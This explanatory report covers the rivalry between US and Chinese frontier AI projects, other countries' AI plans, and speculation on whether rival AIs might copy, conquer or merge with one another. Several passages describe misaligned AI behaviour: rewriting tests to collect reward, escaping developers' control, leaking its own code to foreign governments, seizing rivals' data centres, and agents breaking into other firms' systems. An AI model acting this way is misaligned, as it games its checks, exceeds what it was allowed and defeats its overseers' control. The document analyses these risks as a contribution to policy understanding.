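# Rivalry between national frontier AI projects, and whether rival AIs would absorb one another

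## National frontier AI projects, and three ways one AI could absorb another

A national frontier AI project is the set of companies, state bodies, chips and funds through which a country pursues the most capable artificial intelligence. The United States and China have the two largest. Officials in each country fear what the other could do with a lead, and most writing on the subject concerns that fear, including who is ahead, how the other side might catch up, and whether the contest could end in war. Philosophers and forecasters have also asked whether, if rival countries develop very capable AI systems, more than one would remain in the end. One system might copy another, destroy it, or make a deal with it to become a single system.

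### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The largest models with published sizes have about a trillion weights. During training, computers run text, images and code through the network and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve its outputs. Anyone with the finished weights and the chips to run them can use the model and alter it at will. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

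Training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Analysts often measure computing power, or compute, in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million). With one million, a developer could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The world had about 17 million, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

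Frontier AI projects are expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Smaller developers also spend much more on compute than on staff. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese firms that had to disclose their finances when they went public in January 2026, compute for research and training cost roughly two and a half to three times as much as staff, according to figures Epoch AI took from their filings.

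Staff matter more than that ratio suggests, because most of the compute goes on finding out what works. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Researchers remember how those experiments turned out, and a competitor who learned the results could reproduce the model for a fraction of the price. A thief with the weights would save even more, and would need chips only to run the model. The United States still has more AI researchers than any other country, although Stanford HAI found that the number moving there has dropped by 89% since 2017.

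### Companies, with governments behind them

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI listed for 2025, and universities working alone built one. "Notable" is a broader class than "frontier" and includes models that are historically interesting or heavily cited. The United States accounted for 50 of the models and China for 30. These country counts are uncertain. Stanford HAI's own web summary gives 59 and 35, and a model counts towards a country if even one of its authors worked at an institution there. The twenty developers with the most notable models that year were companies, universities and one non-profit institute. A secret government programme would not appear in such a list, but no public evidence points to a government that builds frontier models wholly by itself.

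"The American AI" refers to at least five competitors: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. They compete for customers but also depend on one another for computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, including Google, while SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba among the most notable Chinese developers. Any claim about what the American AI would do to the Chinese AI treats these eleven firms, most of which run several models, as if they were two AIs.

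In the United States, the heads of AI firms decide when to release a model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares this with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, since in both cases one person makes a decision that could harm millions, but notes that the AI executives hold no public office. The US government started the atomic bomb project and ran it throughout, and *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an opinion piece in Mint, argues that this makes the project the opposite of today's AI development. In 2024, however, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AI. Epoch AI estimated how big such a programme might be from the original's peak share of American GDP, 0.4%, which would be about $122 billion a year today. OpenAI's commitment of some $50 billion for compute in 2026 and Anthropic's current rate of nearly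 $40 billion a year together come to roughly three quarters of that.

The Chinese state invests in AI companies by buying shares. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou firm that startled Western investors in early 2025 with a cheap and powerful model, took outside money for the first time in mid-2026. A government-backed fund put in around $150 million of the $7.4 billion raised, or about 2%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The fund was the only outside investor with voting rights, but the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of the company, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Powerful state-backed institutions joined a further round of nearly $16 billion later that year, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Epoch AI cautions that "Chinese compute"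 in the usual statistics means chips that went to companies based in China, and doesn't imply government ownership.

Either government could take more control of its AI firms. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes growing calls in the United States for deeper state involvement, on the grounds that private laboratories are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage. A government that forced its firms into one programme would reduce the number of separate AI projects without any AI influencing the decision.

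### Superintelligence, and what might follow from it

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, from drug design to military planning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) places it well above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The paper suggests that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs, but treats it as a theoretical possibility for now. Since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the phrase in an official statement need not mean anything so extreme.

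Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A system that earns a reward whenever a program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests. The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and capable systems often find other ways to collect it. Rendall and colleagues explain that good behaviour in training does not prove a system has the intended goals, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and may lead to different behaviour only once the system is in use. Misaligned AI can do harm without malice, and they quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builders of a hydroelectric dam, who flood an anthill even though they have nothing against ants.

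A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state whose AI could find every enemy missile submarine and stop every missile in flight would have one, since nobody could threaten to retaliate. Analysts disagree about whether AI could give a state such an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect espionage to wear away any lead.

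Singleton is the broadest of these terms. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Examples include a world dictator, an elected world republic full of quarrelling parties, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. A decisive strategic advantage may lead to a singleton, but its holder can decline to use it. The United States, for example, was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not found a world government. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he calls the question open. He sees a singleton as attractive because it could end arms races and solve other problems that separate powers cannot.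 The danger is that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set a better example.

### States that use AI, and AIs with goals of their own

Competition between states is often confused with competition between AIs. When states compete, governments and firms use AI to pursue their own goals, as they would use an aircraft or a spy satellite. AIs that compete with each other have goals of their own, and the governments that backed them may be bystanders.

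The sentence "China's AI defeats America's AI" could describe Chinese officers ordering an AI-assisted cyberattack on American data centres, which they can call off. It could also describe a system from a laboratory in Hangzhou that has escaped its developers' control and disables a system in San Francisco, in pursuit of goals that neither government chose. The threat of retaliation may restrain the officers, who have cities to protect, but nobody knows whether it would restrain the escaped system.

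Rendall and colleagues distinguish the two contests when they list the dangers of a race. States have long feared that a rival would overtake them or that an arms race would end in war, but the danger of losing control of the weapon is new. They argue that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped human control could take the top place.

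In a mixed case, an AI could act on its own initiative for goals that its government gave it, and the line between obedience and initiative will not always be easy to draw. The distinction matters because if every AI faithfully serves its owner, two AIs join forces only when their owners want them to, and absorption becomes a matter of ordinary diplomacy, commerce and war. For AIs to absorb one another without their makers' approval, they must have goals and be able to act on them without being told to.

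A misaligned AI could also exploit state rivalry. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues also quote, imagined one that sends its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promises to help them dominate the world.

### Copying, conquest and merger

Copying means taking a rival's capability. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot. Copying across the national divide has therefore already happened, though this instance was ordinary because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights. Developers can also copy without permission, by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) or by theft.

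Copying leaves the original running but makes the systems more alike. Moonshot still had Kimi after Cursor built on it, and there was one more model than before. Under Bostrom's broad definition, all sufficiently advanced agents would together count as a singleton if they came to hold fundamentally the same values, even without conquest or a treaty. One company basing a coding product on another's model falls far short of that.

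Conquest means disabling a rival and taking its resources. An AI might break into the data centres that run a competitor, shut the competitor down and fill the captured chips with copies of itself. No AI is publicly known to have done this to another, and the idea remains conjecture, though the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have at least given it a model. They consider two power-seeking AIs that arrive one after the other. Let *A* be the time the first needs to prepare an attack, *D* the time the second needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the lag between their arrivals. The first AI ends up alone if

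*A* < *L* + *D*.

Each AI also needs time to become capable of acting. In the simple model, this time is the same for both AIs and cancels out, so a slow rise to power does not by itself protect the latecomer. With a lag of about 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3 (all in the same unit of time), a single survivor is almost certain. The chance of a single survivor drops to about 0.3% if the lag is 15 and the attack time is 30, with the same defence time.

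Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards values that favour the attacker. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. Heavy investment may reverse this, because a defender who finds nearly all the flaws leaves little to exploit. A larger number of competing projects, such as the eleven firms in the United States and China, also shortens the lag. The algebra is simple, but the inputs are guesses. More seriously, the model assumes that some attack exists which permanently disables any rival without a ready defence, and that the first AI will want to launch it.

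Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people should prefer several surviving AIs to one, though this is not obvious. Suppose that one AI in ten is aligned with human values. A lone victor would then have a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, whereas a large population of AIs would almost surely include some that side with humanity. They weigh this against the possibility of endless war among the AIs, in which people would be the civilian casualties.

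Merger means an agreement between AIs to form one joint system. If an American and a Chinese superintelligence each doubted they could win a fight, they might hand their chips to a common successor that pursues part of what each wanted. This is also conjecture, and it has less precedent than copying. Companies merge, and engineers can blend the weights of separate models, but people make those decisions. The nearest precedents come from states. Bostrom points to the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, each of which grew out of a world war. Both left their members sovereign, whereas merging AIs would have to give up control, and each would need some way to check that the other had done so.

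## What the United States and China are trying to achieve

No government has proposed merging rival AIs. The Trump administration's declared aim is American dominance of AI. The Chinese leadership wants to use AI throughout the economy and to catch up with the United States. Politicians and executives, most of them American, often go further and describe the two countries as racing each other to superintelligence. Companies in both countries have given plenty of evidence for that description, but the two governments have given much less.

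### American policy

President Donald Trump made "global AI dominance" the policy of the United States in the first days of his second term. His order (Federal Register, 2025) gave his advisers 180 days to draw up a plan, and in July 2025 they produced *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). In its introduction, they compare the contest with the space race and argue that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

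An ecosystem in this sense includes chips, models, applications and the allies who build on them, so the race is largely for customers. Most of the measures fit that reading. The administration wanted to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and power plants, and sell allies complete packages of American hardware and software before they turned to Chinese suppliers. Officials say in the body of the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that slow adoption by large organisations holds AI back more than any shortage of models. They asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how fast American and rival security forces were adopting AI.

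In the plan, officials also called for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and to deny its adversaries advanced chips. They told intelligence agencies to gather information on foreign frontier projects. They wanted data centres that could withstand attack by the most capable states, and agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to cloud companies' computers in a national emergency. They admitted that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposed research on the problem. The plan contains no target for building AGI and does not use that term or "superintelligence".

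Concern about the lead over China also limited the safety rules that Trump would accept. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on frontier models because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. In June he signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, down from up to 90 days in the May draft. Tech Policy Press pointed out that both versions rule out any mandatory licence.

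### "Super intelligence" and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term keeps federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The newspaper attributed the change to AI's poor public image. In one poll, 73% of Americans said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, so the official meaning may narrow.

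The White House released a voluntary accord on AI safety the same day. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with the president of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories represent all five main American frontier developers and the largest supplier of their chips. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft came to the meeting but did not sign.

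In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each must also bring in an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of these measures. The hacking clause was prompted by recent disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method.

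On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They promised only to "aim" for the end of January for the board committees' first review of compliance. The accord does not require anyone to slow down or share research.

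The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in early October, is a task force on AI policy, not a project to build a superintelligence. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the federal personnel office (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

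The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report to the president. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members have told laboratories to report incidents and are considering whether the law should require them to report security breaches. The group's report must also cover the harm too much regulation could do. The White House has disclosed no budget for the group, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that it lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

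### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested what the US government can do when a frontier developer refuses its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

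In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

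The appeals judges in the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same reasoning could apply to any developer that keeps control of its model, because it can change how the model behaves. A government that worried about this consistently would want to hold the weights itself. So far the administration has penalised Anthropic as a supplier but has not taken over its models. Four days after Anthropic lost the appeal, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord at the White House.

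### Chinese policy

China's State Council, the national cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By 2030, its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. The plan covers manufacturing, medicine, city management and defence.

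The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is mostly about getting AI into use. It calls for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These percentages are hard to interpret, because a phone with a built-in assistant might count as much as a factory run entirely by AI, but officials will still have to show progress toward them. A provincial governor can meet such a target with existing models, and a superintelligence built after 2030 would come too late to help.

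Open-weight models serve the same purpose. A Chinese hospital can download a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, run it on its own machines and adapt it to its own records. Publishing the weights also leads foreign developers to build on Chinese models, as Cursor did with Kimi. The US Action Plan says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and it promises to encourage American ones.

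Publishing weights would be a poor way to win a race to superintelligence, since American laboratories can download them on the day of release. It makes more sense for developers who are behind, or for a government that cares most about adoption. But a company that publishes today's model is not committed to publishing the next one, and it could stop as soon as it had a model it wanted to keep from competitors.

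President Xi Jinping said at a national AI conference in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and that countries should together oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI. Mint (2026) interpreted the second remark as a veiled criticism of American limits on chip exports. Xi has also said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and he wants an AI industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

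Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was blunter in an article for state media that September. He called AI the core engine of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He also listed dangers, including threats to Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited the technology. That same weekend, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" meant to hold back a rival.

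Chinese regulators have nevertheless described loss of control in terms that many Western safety researchers would accept. In the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, the cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In the 2026 edition, which came out the day after Chen's article, the regulator added that AI was becoming more capable of deception.

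The framework is guidance and has little force of its own. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the reporters that an existential threat seemed distant. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggested that American staff may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If so, Chinese attitudes could change as Chinese models improve.

### Where the race story comes from

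Americans began to fear losing an AI race when the 2017 plan came out, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper its writer co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two other colleagues. The paper traces who promoted the idea of a race with China and which policies they wanted.

Technology companies used competition with China early on as an argument against regulation. Testifying before the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over users' data, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors if lawmakers restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Defence contractors used the same argument to sell to the military. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much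 on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Wang's comparison depends heavily on what one counts. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 put private investment in AI during 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of nearly twelve to one in America's favor and the reverse of Wang's comparison. These figures exclude spending by China's central and local governments, for which outsiders have no reliable total. But Chinese public bodies would have had to invest about $100 billion that year for the country to match American private investment alone.

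After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, key members of the Biden administration came to think that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to the first country to build it. They tried to keep China from building it first, chiefly by restricting its access to advanced chips.

Transformer attributes much of this to outside advisers. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a national commission that warned in 2021 of China's progress. Amodei proposed in a 2024 essay that a group of allied countries should build AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer a share of the benefits to authoritarian states that became democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. He then launched a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips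 and data centres.

Trump kept the story and used it to justify scrapping his predecessor's order on AI safety. An argument that can support both tighter controls and deregulation will appeal to many people, so its popularity is poor evidence that it is true. Promoters such as Wang could profit from fear of China and still be right about China. The Transformer article accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. It also discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which it lists among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

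### The evidence for a race to superintelligence

The American and Chinese governments both want to lead in AI, but it is much less clear whether either has decided to build superintelligence before the other. That uncertainty makes American policy harder to judge. The United States may have to respond if China is racing, but if China isn't, American talk of a race could persuade Chinese leaders to start one.

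Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues think the idea of an AI race between the United States and China may rest on misconceptions about what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China's AI Plus targets and its developers' habit of publishing model weights support that conclusion. Rendall and colleagues also suspect that policymakers in general, who have no experience of superintelligence, will tend to dismiss it as science fiction.

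Chen's article supports the opposing view. A security minister who calls AI the main battleground with the United States is describing a contest, whatever the adoption targets are. Chinese officials have also acted on this view. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, they reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it had matched Mythos.

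Z.ai and other Chinese companies have named AGI as their goal. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. Self-improvement is the usual explanation of how AI might go quickly from human level to superintelligence, because each system would help build a better successor. Tang also promised billions of dollars for safety work, including research into how AI systems reach their decisions.

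The Chinese leadership has used the term too. In April 2023 the Politburo, a top Communist Party body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot.

The Mythos episode is the best evidence of state pressure, though it is ambiguous. A system that finds security flaws directly threatens Chinese computers, so the government could want its own version without caring about superintelligence. But American companies are openly trying to build superintelligence (Meta named its main AI division after it in 2025). If Chinese officials insist on matching each new American system, China will end up pursuing superintelligence too, even if none of its leaders chose that goal.

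The American government's aims are fairly similar. Its published strategy is about market share, infrastructure and military use, although Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and some of Biden's officials evidently thought in terms of a race to AGI. On the public record, companies in both countries are competing to build AGI or something beyond it, and both governments are helping their own companies to lead. Neither government has published a plan to build superintelligence itself.

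### Secret programmes and single national projects

Governments write public strategies partly to impress voters, investors and rivals, and they have good reason to leave out a secret military project. The absence of AGI from the Action Plan is therefore weak evidence that no such project exists.

Outsiders can learn more from a project's physical scale. An independent programme as large as OpenAI's would need more than a million advanced chips and about as much electricity as a large city, and analysts track both. A large project can still stay secret. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet most Americans learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan. A smaller effort would be far easier to hide. A defence ministry could take a company's finished model, or download an open-weight one, and train it further for its own purposes. This would require a fraction of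 the chips, and the work wouldn't show up in satellite photographs or strategy papers.

Neither state has publicly begun to merge its AI laboratories into one project. The closest American candidate is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by order in November 2025. According to Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order opens by describing a race for global technology dominance. The Energy Department is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of the government's research laboratories and use AI to speed up discovery. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remain separate companies, and the White House accord brings them together only to discuss safety standards. The Action Plan's emergency computing agreements would let the Pentagon take charge of data centres more quickly, but only in a crisis.

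Chinese officials have more informal influence over their companies than American officials do, and a government-backed fund now holds voting shares in DeepSeek. Still, they responded to Mythos by pressing companies to match it, not by creating a joint laboratory. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba continue to compete for customers and staff. If the Chinese leadership decided to combine them, it would probably meet less resistance than an American president would. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases, but a Chinese company seems very unlikely to sue its own defence ministry.

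## What other powers are doing

The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 their developers released 73 cutting-edge AI models, compared with 13 from the rest of the world, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations in *Capability club*. Other governments buy chips, pay for national models, or offer land and electricity to American companies. Few are trying to build the most capable AI, though more began to discuss it after a US government order in June 2026 cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models.

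### The European Union and France

Mistral, in Paris, is probably the strongest AI developer outside the United States and China. In October 2026 it released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, about 49 billion of which are active at a time. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. Each chip does the work of two or three H100s, so together they had less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. According to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026), Mistral says Large 4 significantly outperforms every open-weight model from America or Europe. The company left the closed American models out of its published comparisons and chose rivals such as Z.ai's GLM 5.2. In a hacking test of 19 tasks, Large 4 solved 18 and GLM 5.2 solved 16. Gerke considers the stronger OpenAI and Anthropic models well ahead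 in software development. Mistral raised about $3.4 billion in September, roughly a third of what Anthropic spent on compute that quarter.

The European Union mostly pays for shared computers. Its 19 "AI factories" give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers, and in July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". It offers up to €10 billion in EU and national money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from investors (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories'*). Only about €1 billion of this is committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*), which matches the most the EU would pay all seven sites in the first phase. Up to €4 billion more would follow in the second. The winners should sign contracts in 2027 and open their sites within 18 months. American technology companies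 plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026 alone, about twenty times the whole European package (The Decoder, *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*).

EU officials have also proposed a fund of about €50 billion to buy stakes in AI, quantum and other technology companies. It would start in 2028 and has no fixed budget yet, according to CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum*. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen conceded in November 2026 that Europe "may be behind" on frontier models. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reported that she wants hospitals, factories and farms to adopt AI within months, and that her industrial AI envoy proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. France, which exports nuclear electricity, also wants to host data centres. In February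 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private pledges for AI.

### Britain, India and the Gulf states

Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Ministers have promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, mainly for researchers and start-ups. The government has specialised in testing other developers' models through its AI Security Institute. In October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced better cyber defences and said the government would consider a legal duty to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

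India is one of the world's largest users of AI. Its government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.2 billion, for computing capacity, data, start-ups and training, as The Daily Jagran (2026) reported. By late 2025 the mission was offering Indian developers some 38,000 chips at subsidised prices. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, used subsidised chips to train a model for Indian languages with 105 billion weights, about a tenth as many as Large 4. India is also becoming a host for data centres. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion project in Visakhapatnam.

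The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, land and cheap energy, and they mainly want to host data centres. G42, an Emirati company, is building a one-gigawatt data centre called Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which would cost about $190 billion based on Epoch AI's estimate of data centre costs. The chips require American export licences, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A government institute in Abu Dhabi also publishes its own open-weight models, called Falcon, but they are well behind the frontier.

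### Russia, Japan and South Korea

Russia has developers but few advanced chips. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank, published a version of its GigaChat model with 702 billion weights in November 2025, so Russian engineers can build a large model. The United States and its allies have banned sales of advanced chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the 2025 world supercomputer rankings, Russia's fastest machine, owned by the internet company Yandex, ran at about 21.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), while Germany's JUPITER reached about 1,000. Owners enter the rankings voluntarily, so Russia may have more computing power than the rankings show, but probably not enough for a frontier model.

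Japan's cabinet set aside about 1.23 trillion yen, or $8 billion, for chips and AI in its draft budget for the year from April 2026. About 387 billion yen of that was for domestic AI models, data infrastructure and AI for robots, which Japanese manufacturers have decades of experience making. The government wants a capable Japanese model that companies can adapt, but it has put far more public money into making chips.

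South Korea is trying harder than the others to build a national model. In 2025 its government chose five teams, gave them computing power and told them to reach 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. It dropped two teams in January 2026, including the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The government had also proposed spending 10.1 trillion won, about $7 billion, on AI in 2026. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and four Korean companies over several years. Many will go to car and chip factories, but the total is far more than Mistral has used.

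### Getting AI without reaching the frontier

A country that cannot build the best AI can still use it. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued that middle powers (countries with real influence but far fewer resources than the United States or China) should compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. How well this works depends on the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment call the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). If the gap is small, countries can manage with a model that is free or arrives late, but if it is large and progress is fast, any country the leaders shut out falls further behind every month.

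A country that depends on American models gets the best systems cheaply, but only for as long as the US government allows it. In 2026, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Mythos or its more limited public version, Fable. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials exempted some trusted partners two weeks later and eventually lifted the restrictions.

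Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and did not seriously consider its allies. Such an episode is hard to guard against, because an ally can bargain over a deliberate threat but has little to offer an administration that wasn't thinking about it.

Once a country has downloaded Chinese open weights, no one can switch them off in this way. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Like Cursor's use of Kimi, this is copying with the owner's permission. A country that relies on such models still needs chips to run them, and it has no guarantee of getting the next models.

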